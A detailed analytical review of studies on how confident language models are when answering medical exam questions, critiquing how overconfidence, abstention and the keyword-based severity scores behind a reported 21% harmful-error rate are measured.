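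On Kim and colleagues' own questions, five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The leading models did much better on 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Kim and colleagues ran each of their questions 15 times and measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. By this measure, the best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were more so.

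The agreement figures may be too high, however. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. A model given nearly the same prompt 15 times, with little randomness, will usually give the same answer.

It is also uncertain whether familiar cues caused the errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert review checked the questions' content but not whether the questions measure fixation. In one case, o1 claimed that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with a special cuff. The researchers attribute this to a habit of rechecking doubtful readings, but it is also a factual error about cuffs. A stronger test would use two versions of each question, one with the misleading cue and one without, and compare both accuracy and confidence. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025,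 so later models may do better.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly. They gave 17 models questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and a set of difficult real cases published in JAMA journals. Each question first appeared with its right answer and one of its original wrong options. They then restored the other wrong options one at a time, and accuracy fell with each addition. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-72B lost 7 points with the second wrong option and 4 more with the third. Some loss is unavoidable, because the chance of guessing right falls from 50% with two options to 25% with four.

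In the next experiment, an option to abstain, worded in one of three ways, replaced the right answer. On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" more than half the time, but "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. The cases and wrong options stayed the same, so changing the label alone moved about a quarter of GPT-5.2's answers from abstaining to a wrong option. A model that has ruled out every other option has grounds to choose "None of the Above" but not "I don't know", though this difference in meaning doesn't justify choosing an option it has ruled out.

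When "None of the Above" and "I don't know" were both available, the 17 models rarely admitted uncertainty on any of the datasets:

| Average over 17 models | MedMCQA | MedQA | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "I don't know" | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Chose a wrong option | 63% | 52% | 71% |

In tests by Guo and colleagues, models chose wrong options most often and said "I don't know" least often on the JAMA cases. This fits the idea that expressed doubt does not rise with difficulty. But the researchers recorded only the models' choices, so a wrong choice could have had a confidence of 40% or 99%. They suspect that this pattern comes from training on human feedback, which can favour answers that seem helpful. They did not test this explanation, because all the models they used were already instruction-tuned.

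They also report that the gap between accuracy and abstention, which they call the "humility deficit", widens in larger models. Part of this widening follows from the definition. If a larger model answers more questions correctly but abstains as often as a smaller one, the gap grows even though the larger model is just as cautious.

### Confidence may not respond to missing evidence

A doctor who has not seen a crucial test result should be less sure of the diagnosis. Exam questions give a model few examples of missing information, because nearly all of them include enough to choose an answer. The model may therefore score the options the same way whether or not the decisive finding is there.

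Tahermazandarani and colleagues added one of three warnings to each MedMCQA question, ranging from a mild remark that some details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously because the information might be insufficient. Accuracy and most of the stated confidences barely changed. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 0.909 with no warning to 0.895 with the strongest one, and GPT-5's fell from 0.809 to 0.798.

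GPT-4o-mini responded more to the notes. Its confidence fell from 0.901 to 0.860, and its confident errors, counted at a cut-off of 0.8, fell from 24.8% of questions to 16.2%. The paper's claim that the notes produced no meaningful reduction in any model is therefore a little too strong. It is also debatable whether confidence should have fallen at all, because the warning was false and the researchers hadn't removed anything.

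Taking out the right answer had a larger effect, although not always in the expected direction:

| Model | Stated confidence, unaltered | Stated confidence, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.809 | 0.691 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.863 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.871 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
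| Mistral-7B | 0.987 | 0.998 | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.908 | 0.970 | 15.6% | 82.8% |

The two small open models became more confident. The paper's figures for Llama can't all be right, because the rate of confident errors is higher than the total rate of wrong answers (79.8%). Mistral's figures are consistent, and nearly every wrong answer it gave was a confident error.

GPT-5 is a partial exception because its confidence fell by 12 points, although it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. Fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers were confident errors, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's confidence would have given a reader some warning, although its answers alone would have looked worse than GPT-4o's.

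This experiment removes an answer option and leaves the clinical details unchanged, although the paper's subtitle refers to "missing clinical information". The filgrastim question, for example, still contains everything needed to work out the answer after "neutropenia" is removed from the options, so "insufficient information" is not really true. The test is closer to the "None of the Above" experiment than to a case with a missing blood test.

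In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and remove the clinical details needed to answer questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. Altering a dose or a vital sign, by contrast, changes the evidence without removing any. Human annotators rated the importance of the deleted details at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, and judged that abstaining was appropriate in 78% of the cases they labelled.

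The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty. Deleting the details changed the size of the sets much less than adding an option to abstain did. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the set can also include the extra option. Still, the small effect of the deletions is consistent with option probabilities that respond weakly to missing evidence.

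Models abstained in only 13% of the cases where annotators thought they should. This figure may rest on very few questions, because the percentages in the human evaluation would all fit a sample of 49, in which 38 questions called for abstention and models abstained on 5 of those. If that was the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%, which is still low.

### Repeated samples can agree on the same mistake

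If a model picks option B with probability 0.95 on each run, the agreement among repeated samples will average about 0.95 whether B is right or wrong. Extra runs make the estimate of that probability more precise but add no information about whether B is correct.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how far this can go. When Hossain and colleagues used agreement among its samples as the confidence, its accuracy on MedMCQA was 0.495 and its ECE was 0.484. If that ECE equals the overconfidence gap, it sets a minimum for the agreement on wrong answers. Even if the samples agreed completely on every right answer, the wrong ones must have averaged at least

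$$\frac{\text{gap}}{1-\text{accuracy}}=\frac{0.484}{0.505}\approx0.96.$$

The same calculation for MedQA gives about 0.97. So on both exams the samples were almost unanimous even when they were wrong, and the exam with more wrong answers had more such mistakes. More randomness in the sampling would probably have lowered the agreement, but it would not have improved the model's medical knowledge.

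Checking whether an explanation is consistent with itself has a similar weakness. Martinez had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer a question and explain its reasoning, then extracted up to four factual claims from the explanation. The model answered a question about each claim twice, once with the explanation in view and once without. Martinez then multiplied the model's initial confidence by the share of claims on which the two answers matched. With four claims, a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.675 if the answers differ on one claim, but stays at 0.9 if they match on all four, even if all four claims are false.

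The full system combined four copies of the model, each prompted as a different specialist, and weighted their votes by these checked confidences. Martinez tested it on 250 questions from each exam, most of them chosen because the specialists disagreed:

| Setup | Measure | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | Accuracy | 0.544 | 0.428 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| One specialist, with checking | Accuracy | 0.544 | 0.428 |
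| | Mean confidence | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| Four specialists, with checking | Accuracy | 0.592 | 0.440 |
| | Mean confidence | 0.569 | 0.548 |

The single specialist was nearly 12 points less accurate on MedMCQA than on the other exam, but almost equally confident. Checking cut its confidence by about half on both exams, which greatly reduced the ECE, but left it slightly more confident on MedMCQA, where it did worse. With four specialists, accuracy was 15 points lower on MedMCQA, but confidence was only 2 points lower. The checks brought confidence down to a more reasonable level, but didn't make it reflect the difference in accuracy between the exams.

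Checking also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On MedMCQA, it lowered the single specialist's AUROC from 0.536 to 0.503, about chance level. Adding the checks to the four-specialist system lowered its accuracy on the same dataset from 46.8% to 44.0%, a net loss of seven questions. Martinez attributes this loss to specialists whose reasoning was consistent but factually wrong, and that could override a correct majority because their confidence stayed high after the check. That explanation is plausible, but Martinez doesn't count such cases, and a difference of seven questions could be due to chance.

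Kim and colleagues found something similar in a stronger model. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight correctly in at most 4 runs. The other three fell in between. They do not report whether the model chose the same wrong option each time it missed a given question.

### Medical fine-tuning may raise confidence more than knowledge

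Developers often fine-tune a general model by training it further on medical text. Training that raises the probability of the right answer can keep widening the gaps between the model's scores for the answer options, even after it gets the training questions right. If the gaps also widen on questions the model gets wrong, it will become more confident in its wrong answers.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medically tuned model of the same size and design. In one task, the models read a clinical note and had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they judged whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

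| Task | Test items | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The difference on definitions could be due to chance, but the difference on jargon is too large for that. On both tasks, the medical model was more overconfident, and its high-confidence answers were correct less often than the general model's.

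The errors on the jargon task suggest why confidence stays high when accuracy falls. The medical model was wrong and the general model right on 368 items, and in 367 of these the medical model had labeled ordinary words such as "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. On these items, it scored the wrong answer 3.04 higher than the right one on average. On the 197 items where only the general model was wrong, the gap was 1.64. With two options, those gaps correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%, so the medical model was more confident in its errors than the general model was.

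Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal part of the two models contributed directly to the scores. Mostly the same parts were useful for the tasks in both models, but the medical model gave more weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing the weight of those parts raised the medical model's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthened existing associations and added little knowledge. The method tracks only direct contributions, so it could miss changes that act through later parts of the model.

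An earlier comparison points partly the other way. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on true-or-false medical statements generated from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. MeLLaMA-13B, a medical model, was fairly well calibrated at confidences above 0.5, while the general models were erratic. But Meditron-7B, another medical model, was overconfident at confidences between 0.4 and 0.8, and the paper calls its calibration "far from satisfactory".

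Li and colleagues did not compare the medical models with the general models they were built from. They compared MeLLaMA-13B's curve with those of general models that had about three to eight billion parameters and came from other families or versions, so size and original training could account for the difference. Accuracy probably matters as well, since the two medical models scored 82% and 83% while the Llama 3 models averaged 68%. Always answering "false" would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the statements were false.

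Keng and Sun compare a better-matched pair of models, but only one pair, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning because the models also differ in training data and method. They tried to train their own medical version for a cleaner comparison but could not get a reliable model. The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Medical training may improve calibration when it adds enough knowledge to justify the extra confidence, and worsen it when it doesn't.

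### Which explanations researchers tested across exams

Only Hossain et al. and Martinez measured confidence on both MedMCQA and MedQA, in their experiments on agreement and self-consistency. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B, so larger models may behave differently.

Guo and colleagues used three datasets to test the effect of wording but did not measure confidence. Kim and colleagues compared confidence on questions written to mislead with confidence on ordinary clinical questions. Machcha and colleagues deleted evidence from questions in two banks and compared the altered and original versions within each bank, but they did not compare the banks with each other.

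The test of option probabilities with the right answer removed used only MedMCQA. The arithmetic applies to any exam, but how often a weak association gives one option a much higher probability than the rest could vary between exams. The two studies of medical fine-tuning used no exam questions. Running a general model and its medically tuned version on both MedMCQA and MedQA, with the same confidence measure, would show whether fine-tuning contributes to calibration drift.

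## What the 21% figure for high-severity errors measures

Hossain and colleagues report that uncorrected models make confident errors on about 21% of high-severity questions after the move from MedMCQA to MedQA. The rate rises from 5.6% to 21.3% for PubMedBERT and from 6.7% to 21.7% for BioBERT. They present this as their strongest result and call the models "acutely dangerous" under domain shift.

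An answer counts towards the 21% if it is wrong, its confidence is at least 0.8, and the question is labelled high-severity. The 0.8 cut-off appears to apply to the entropy score. With four options, reaching that score requires the model to give its top option a probability of at least 0.92 to 0.94. The severity label comes from a keyword search of the question, which seems to account for most of the rise from about 6% to 21%.

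### How a question gets its severity label

Hossain and colleagues use keywords and text patterns to sort questions into 13 categories, each with a weight for the clinical harm of a confident error. A question can fall into several categories, and it is high-severity if at least one of them has a weight of 2.5 or more.

| Category | Weight | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Medication or drug interaction | 3.0 | "-pril", "-olol", "-statin", "-mab", a dose, "contraindicated" |
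| Diagnosis | 3.0 | "diagnosis", "most likely", "consistent with" |
| Treatment | 3.0 | "treat", "therapy", "management", "next step" |
| High-severity case | 3.0 | "acute", "severe", "sepsis", "ICU" |
| Risk or prognosis | 2.5 | "prognosis", "mortality", "survival" |
| Rare condition | 2.5 | "rare", "atypical", "syndrome", "congenital" |
| Laboratory result | 2.0 | "serum", "creatinine", "titer" |
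| Many numbers | 2.0 | Four or more numbers or units |
| Ambiguous symptoms | 2.0 | "vague", "nonspecific", "could be" |
| Missing evidence | 2.0 | "unknown", "not available", "no history" |
| Contradictory evidence | 2.0 | "however", "despite", "conflicting" |
| Many negations | 1.5 | Three or more of "no", "not", "denies" and similar words |
| Low severity | 1.0 | No higher-risk category applies |

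Here is an invented question in the style of MedQA:

> A 24-year-old woman has had an itchy rash on her wrist for 3 days, under the metal buckle of a new watch. She has no history of skin disease and is in no acute distress. Her temperature is 36.8°C, her pulse is 72 bpm and her blood pressure is 118/76 mmHg. What is the most likely diagnosis?

The answer is an allergic reaction to the buckle, probably to its nickel, and the main treatment is to stop wearing the watch. But the words "most likely" and "diagnosis" put the question in the diagnosis category, which has a weight of 3.0. The word "acute" puts it in the high-severity category, even though the phrase is "no acute distress". Her normal vital signs include enough numbers to put it in another category, and "no history" counts as missing evidence. A wrong answer given with enough confidence would therefore count as a harmful confident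 error.

An invented question in the style of MedMCQA is "What is the antidote for paracetamol overdose?", with the options acetylcysteine, naloxone, flumazenil and atropine. A doctor who acted on a wrong answer could leave a patient to die of liver failure. The question would still get the low-severity label, because neither it nor its options contain any of the triggers in the table. Replacing "antidote" with "first-line treatment" would move the question to the treatment category, with a weight of 3.0, although the answer and the danger to the patient would be the same.

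The published triggers are examples, and the full lists may include words such as "antidote" or "overdose". A longer list would still match words regardless of their meaning. For example, "syndrome" puts irritable bowel syndrome, which is common and seldom dangerous, in the category for rare conditions. The ending "-statin" matches cholesterol drugs such as atorvastatin, but also the hormone somatostatin.

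Keyword labels have proved too broad elsewhere. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) used keyword rules to sort the faults in rejected AI-written test questions, then had GPT-5.1 relabel 450 of them from the same feedback. The rules caught about 95% of the explanation errors that GPT-5.1 identified, but GPT-5.1 agreed with only 69% of the explanation-error labels and 76% of the factual-error labels that the rules assigned. The rules also overcounted more in some question formats than in others. In one format, both methods found factual errors in 44.7% of the questions, while in another the rules found them in 22% and GPT-5.1 in 10%. The study is not about medicine, and GPT-5.1 can be wrong, but the variation may be relevant here because MedQA and MedMCQA also differ sharply in format.

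Severity is also labeled per question, so every wrong option gets the same label. For the woman with the rash, mistaking the allergy for ordinary eczema would do little harm, while a diagnosis of skin cancer could lead to unnecessary surgery. Clinicians could instead rate each wrong answer, as three radiology doctors did for *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026).

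Hossain and colleagues call their labels "heuristic evaluation strata, not ground-truth clinical labels". The labels come from explicit rules, which anyone can apply to thousands of questions at almost no cost and get the same result each time. But readers can easily forget that the labels are heuristic when the paper discusses "confident high-severity errors".

### Whether the 21% is a share of severe questions or of all questions

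The 21% figure is probably a share of all questions, although the wording "21% of high-severity items" implies a share of only the high-severity ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested on 200 questions from each dataset, and all seven of its harmful-error rates, such as 0.265 and 0.115, are multiples of 1/200. If the researchers had divided by some smaller number of severe questions, each rate would have only about a one-in-five chance of having 0 or 5 as its third decimal, so it would be a surprising coincidence for all seven to do so. The encoders' rates were presumably calculated the same way.

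If so, Qwen's rates convert directly into numbers of questions:

| Confidence measure | Count out of 200 | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Wrong answers | 101 | 63 |
| | Harmful confident errors | 23 | 53 |
| | Minimum share of wrong answers with a high-severity label | 23% | 84% |
| Stated by the model | Wrong answers | 104 | 62 |
| | Harmful confident errors | 25 | 52 |
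| | Minimum share of wrong answers with a high-severity label | 24% | 84% |

The shares are minimums because a wrong answer below the cut-off could also be on a high-severity question. On MedQA, at least 53 of Qwen's 63 wrong answers (84%) were on such questions. Qwen's errors are concentrated on high-severity questions only if the label is less common across MedQA as a whole. If 84% of all MedQA questions carried it, a model that made mistakes at random would also have about 84% of them on high-severity questions. The paper doesn't give the share of questions with the label in either dataset.

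Tests on MedMCQA at a range of cut-offs allow a closer comparison, because they give the confident and harmful errors at the same cut-off for the two encoders with the MedBayes-Lite layer. At a cut-off of 0.5, the models answered 25.1% of the questions and got 39.7% of those wrong, so confident errors made up 10.0% of all questions. The harmful-error rate was 3.5%. If that rate is also a share of all questions, about 35% of the confident errors carried a high-severity label at this cut-off, and 34% did at a cut-off of 0.6.

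If the 3.5% is instead a share of high-severity questions only, those questions were about a third as likely as the average question to get a confident wrong answer (3.5% compared with 10.0%). This would contradict the paper's claim that confident errors are concentrated in high-severity questions. So the MedMCQA figures either count against that claim or leave it undecided, depending on the denominator.

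Hossain and colleagues write that they release the prediction for each question with their code. Anyone with those files could count the labels to determine both the denominator and the share of severe questions in each dataset.

### Why the rate rises almost fourfold on MedQA

If the rate is a share of all questions, it is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{harmful rate}=\text{confident error rate}\times\text{share of confident errors with a severe label}.$$

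Only the first number describes how the model behaves when it is wrong. The second also depends on how the exam words its questions. Hossain and colleagues don't separate them, but the tables hold enough for an estimate. Coverage times the error rate among accepted answers gives the confident errors at a cut-off of 0.7:

| Model | Measure | MedMCQA | MedQA | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | Confident errors at 0.7 | 23.2% | 30.5% | 1.3-fold |
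| | Harmful confident errors at 0.8 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 3.8-fold |
| BioBERT | Confident errors at 0.7 | 27.6% | 34.6% | 1.3-fold |
| | Harmful confident errors at 0.8 | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.2-fold |

PubMedBERT's confident errors grew by about a third, while the harmful ones among them almost quadrupled. If confident errors grew equally at both cut-offs, the share labelled severe must have grown about 2.9-fold for PubMedBERT and 2.6-fold for BioBERT, so most of the rise in harmful errors would come from the labels.

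The different cut-offs leave some doubt, because errors above 0.8 could have grown faster than errors above 0.7. But they would have had to grow far faster to explain the whole rise for PubMedBERT. Even if every MedQA error above 0.7 was also above 0.8, errors above 0.8 could have made up no more than 8.0% of the MedMCQA questions (30.5% divided by 3.8). Only about a third of the MedMCQA errors above 0.7 would then have been above 0.8, compared with all of those on MedQA. That would be odd for a model that answered 54.1% of the questions at the 0.7 cut-off on both exams.

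Qwen avoids the problem of different cut-offs, because its harmful errors can be set against its wrong answers. The agreement on its wrong MedMCQA answers averaged at least 0.96 if the model was overconfident throughout. Each wrong answer with an agreement below 0.8 is more than 0.2 short of full agreement, so with an average shortfall of 0.04, no more than about a fifth of the wrong answers could be that low. The same reasoning gives about an eighth on MedQA. If the cut-off applies to the agreement itself, the results are as follows:

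| Qwen, agreement among samples | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors, share of all questions | 40% to 51% | 27% to 32% |
| Harmful confident errors, share of all questions | 11.5% | 26.5% |
| Share of confident errors with a severe label | 23% to 29% | 84% to 96% |

Qwen made fewer confident errors on MedQA than on MedMCQA, but more than twice as many harmful ones. It was more accurate and better calibrated on MedQA, and its harmful-error rate was higher only because the share of errors with a severe label was roughly three or four times as large. The harmful-error rate alone would therefore give readers the false impression that Qwen's overconfidence was much more dangerous on MedQA.

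One reason for the difference in labels is the two exams' standard wording, since either "most likely" or "diagnosis" is enough for a severe label. *Counting Clues* (2025), which compares a simple statistical method with a language model on diagnosis questions, found 719 questions in the MedQA training set that use the two most common phrasings of "the most likely diagnosis". The MedMCQA training set has 642 questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis, out of the 182,822 that Pal and colleagues count. Even if the 719 are taken as a share of all 12,723 US questions in MedQA, not just the training set, the phrase is about 16 times as common in MedQA as in MedMCQA.

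Length alone could also produce a difference of this size. MedQA questions, being about nine times as long, offer about nine times as many chances for a word to match. Suppose, as a simplification, that trigger words are equally common in both exams and fall at random. If 23% of MedMCQA questions contain at least one trigger for a severe category, 77% contain none. A question 9.2 times as long would contain none with probability

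$$0.77^{9.2}\approx0.09,$$

so about 91% of MedQA questions would get a severe label. That is within the 84% to 96% range for Qwen's confident errors on MedQA. Real trigger words don't fall at random, and the 23% comes from Qwen's errors, not from a count of all questions. Still, the calculation shows that the labels could differ this much even if the questions were equally serious.

MedQA may contain more questions where a mistake would harm a patient, since it has more patient cases and fewer questions about isolated facts. Some of the increase in severe labels could therefore reflect a real difference in clinical stakes. But that difference would be between the exams, so a model could make confident errors at the same rate on both and still have a higher harmful-error rate on MedQA.

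Dividing by the number of severe questions would remove much of this effect. If 35% of MedMCQA questions and 90% of MedQA questions are labeled severe, PubMedBERT would have made confident errors on 16% of the severe questions in MedMCQA and 24% of those in MedQA. If only 25% of MedMCQA questions are labeled severe, its MedMCQA rate would be 22%, close to its MedQA rate. These shares are guesses based on the labels of the models' wrong answers, but the fourfold increase disappears in both cases.

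### The chart of errors by category

Hossain and colleagues also plot harmful errors on the MedMCQA questions by category. They report that the uncorrected models' harmful errors are concentrated in the categories for high-severity cases, diagnosis, treatment and medication, "where confident error is most costly". But part of this result follows from the definition of a harmful error.

All four of those categories have a weight of 3.0, so every confident error in them counts as harmful. In a lighter category, such as laboratory results, a confident error counts only if the question also belongs to a heavier category. A question with the low-severity label belongs to no heavier category, so its errors can never count. Suppose a model makes confident errors on exactly 20% of the questions in every category, and 40% of the laboratory questions also carry a severe label. The chart would look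 like this:

| Category | All confident errors | Harmful confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20% | 20% |
| Laboratory result | 20% | 8% |
| Low severity | 20% | 0% |

This hypothetical model is equally unreliable in every category, but its harmful errors appear to be concentrated in the most dangerous one. The laboratory figure assumes that confident errors are as common on laboratory questions labeled severe as on other laboratory questions.

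Differences among the heavily weighted categories are more informative. Every confident error also counts as harmful in the categories for prognosis and rare conditions, which have a weight of 2.5. If the models' rates are lower there than for diagnosis or treatment, the definition of a harmful error can't explain the difference, but the subject, the difficulty of the questions or chance could. Testing the broader claim would require the same chart with all confident errors in each category, whether or not they count as harmful.

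### The Clinical Uncertainty Score

The same severity weights go into a summary measure that Hossain and colleagues introduce, the Clinical Uncertainty Score (CUS). It is the expected calibration error with an extra factor for each confidence bin:

$$\mathrm{CUS}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|\times P(b)\times w_{\text{clinical}}(b)$$

Here $P(b)$ is the share of answers in bin $b$, and $w_{\text{clinical}}(b)$ is the bin's severity weight. If every weight were 1, CUS would equal the ECE. Lower scores are better. The purpose of the weights is reasonable, because ECE gives a miscalibrated answer about a drug dose the same weight as one about the history of medicine.

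To evaluate CUS, the researchers divided their results into 739 groups, each with one model, one calibration method and one severity category. Across these groups, CUS had a correlation of 0.88 with the harmful-error rate, and they conclude that it tracks clinical failure.

However, severity affects both sides of that correlation. Take two groups with the same ECE of 0.20 and the same confident error rate of 15%, one in the diagnosis category and one in the low-severity category. If each bin takes its category's weight, the groups compare like this:

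| Group | ECE | CUS | Harmful-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (weight 3.0) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Low severity (weight 1.0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |

The model made the same number of confident errors and was equally miscalibrated in both groups, so CUS and the harmful-error rate are both higher for diagnosis only because of the labels. A high correlation across many such groups therefore doesn't show that CUS predicts harm to patients.

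Overconfidence also contributes to the correlation. When a calibration method lowers a model's confidence, fewer wrong answers reach the cut-off, and the calibration error usually falls as well. Plain ECE, which has no severity weights, already accounts for 60% of the variation in the harmful-error rate across groups (a correlation of about 0.78). Adding CUS raises the share to 79%. Hossain and colleagues take this increase as evidence that CUS captures something about clinical failure that ECE misses. CUS does capture the severity labels, but the harmful-error rate is itself defined using those labels.

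The increase is largest for Qwen, where ECE alone accounts for 22% of the variation and ECE and CUS together account for 76%. This may be because Qwen is highly confident almost everywhere, so its harmful-error rate depends more on which questions are labeled severe.

The correlation of −0.81 between CUS and the proportion of wrong answers that a model declines to give doesn't have this problem, because that proportion doesn't involve severity. But overconfidence alone could explain the correlation, since an overconfident model has both a high calibration error and few answers below the cut-off. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.90 between CUS and severity-weighted error, but both of those measures include severity weights.

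The 739 groups also make the evidence look more precise than it is, because they are far from independent. The same questions appear again under each model and method, and a question with several labels appears in several categories. If the calculation treats the groups as independent, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the exact weights by randomly changing each category's weight by up to 25% in either direction, 20 times. The correlation stayed between 0.87 and 0.89, so it makes little difference whether a diagnosis question has a weight of 3.0 or 2.6. But a category that started at 3.0 could not fall below 2.25, and the low-severity category could not rise above 1.25, so their order never changed. The test also kept the same keywords for assigning questions to categories.

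A more demanding test would be to shuffle the severity labels among the questions and recalculate both CUS and the harmful-error rate. If the correlation stayed near 0.88 with shuffled labels, the original figure would not be evidence that the real labels identify dangerous questions. Hossain and colleagues describe CUS as an extension of ECE, not an independent measure, and call its weights "a modeling choice". They use it only as a supplement to the standard measures.

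## Whether clinically dangerous questions attract confident errors

The keyword labels behind the 21% figure can't show whether models make confident errors more often on dangerous questions, but models may still do so. Testing this requires comparing the rate of confident errors on severe questions with the rate on other questions from the same exam, with the two groups matched in difficulty, length and question type. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison, though several address parts of it.

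### Comparing like with like

As with Qwen's errors on MedQA, a count of confident errors means little without the number of severe questions in the exam. Here is an invented exam of 1,000 questions:

| | Severe questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 800 | 200 |
| Confident errors | 160 | 40 |
| Share of all confident errors | 80% | 20% |
| Confident-error rate | 20% | 20% |

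Severe questions hold four fifths of the confident errors only because they make up four fifths of the exam.

Even a difference in rates can have another cause. Suppose a model makes confident errors on 30% of long patient cases and 10% of one-line questions, whatever the danger to the patient, and most of the severe questions are long cases:

| Confident errors | Severe questions | Other questions |
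|---|---|---|
| Long cases | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| One-line questions | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All | 50 of 200 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The overall rate of confident errors is ten percentage points higher on high-severity questions, but there is no difference among questions of the same length. Question type could also produce an overall gap if, for example, most high-severity questions asked about treatment and most of the others asked about anatomy.

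Difficulty is harder to handle, because it may be part of what makes a question dangerous. The confident-error rate is a product:

$$\text{confident-error rate}=\text{error rate}\times\text{share of errors that are confident}.$$

Matching severe and less severe questions by how often the model answers them correctly holds the error rate fixed, so the comparison tests only whether the model's mistakes are more confident on severe questions. A hospital would also want the rates of confident errors without matching, since a confident error harms the patient just as much when the question is hard.

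A study would also need about 900 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. The US test set of MedQA has 1,273 questions in total.

### Why severity might matter, and why it might not

Hossain and colleagues give a clinical reason for each of their severity categories. For example, they describe rare conditions as both uncertain and high-stakes, and questions full of numbers as easy to misread. These reasons could plausibly explain the models' errors, but they did not test whether this is so.

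A rare disease appears less often in the text a model learned from, so the model may choose a common disease with similar symptoms. An atypical presentation can also mislead it. An older patient having a heart attack may have nausea and fatigue but no chest pain, which makes a stomach complaint look more likely. In a treatment question, several options may work against the disease while only one is safe for the patient, perhaps because she is pregnant. Sometimes changing a single number changes the answer, even if the rest of the question stays the same. A patient with muscle weakness and a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L needs emergency treatment, but a level of 3.8 is normal.

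These features may be more common in dangerous questions, but they are distinct from danger. A rare skin condition can be harmless, while a heart attack with typical symptoms is deadly but common and much written about. In Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), 20 models read summaries of synthetic patients and decided which patients needed more than routine care. Excluding Meta's Llama models, none missed a case of heart attack, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). Yet GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models in the test, missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers. All four conditions can kill, so danger alone doesn't reliably predict where models go wrong.

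A more basic reason to doubt a direct link is that confidence doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. If a perfectly calibrated model gets 90% of questions right on both fatal drug doses and the history of medicine, its average confidence is 0.9 on both. When a model learns to predict text, the penalty for a poor prediction depends on the probability it gave to the right word, not on what a mistake would do to a patient. Higher stakes therefore don't directly make the model more or less confident.

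The cost of an error belongs in the decision about whether to rely on the answer. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $d$ the cost of asking a doctor instead, and $p$ a well-calibrated confidence. Relying on the model is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C<d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{d}{C}.$$

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as having to ask a doctor, the model's confidence must be above 0.8 to justify relying on its answer. If a wrong answer is fifty times as bad, the confidence must be above 0.98. A reader who applies a cut-off of 0.8 to every question will therefore accept too much risk on the dangerous ones, even if the model is equally well calibrated on dangerous and less dangerous questions.

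MedSafe-Dx separates how likely a diagnosis is from how harmful it would be to miss. Each model lists up to five diagnoses with a probability for each, and can then flag one as concerning. A model may be right to flag a pulmonary embolism even if it assigns it a probability of only 5%.

### Differences between specialties and question types

Without severity labels, specialty and question type offer some indirect evidence. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,810 questions. The 870 from MedQA and MedMCQA covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics. The other 940 covered five fields that exam datasets often neglect, such as occupational therapy. A Llama model sorted the questions into six types, and its labels matched a human's on 94% of a 100-question sample.

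Accuracy varied considerably by type. Here are the results for four of the models, leaving out the mixed category "other":

| Question type | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 53.8% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
| Treatment | 54.3% | 77.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnostic test | 57.0% | 81.8% | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Definition | 64.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
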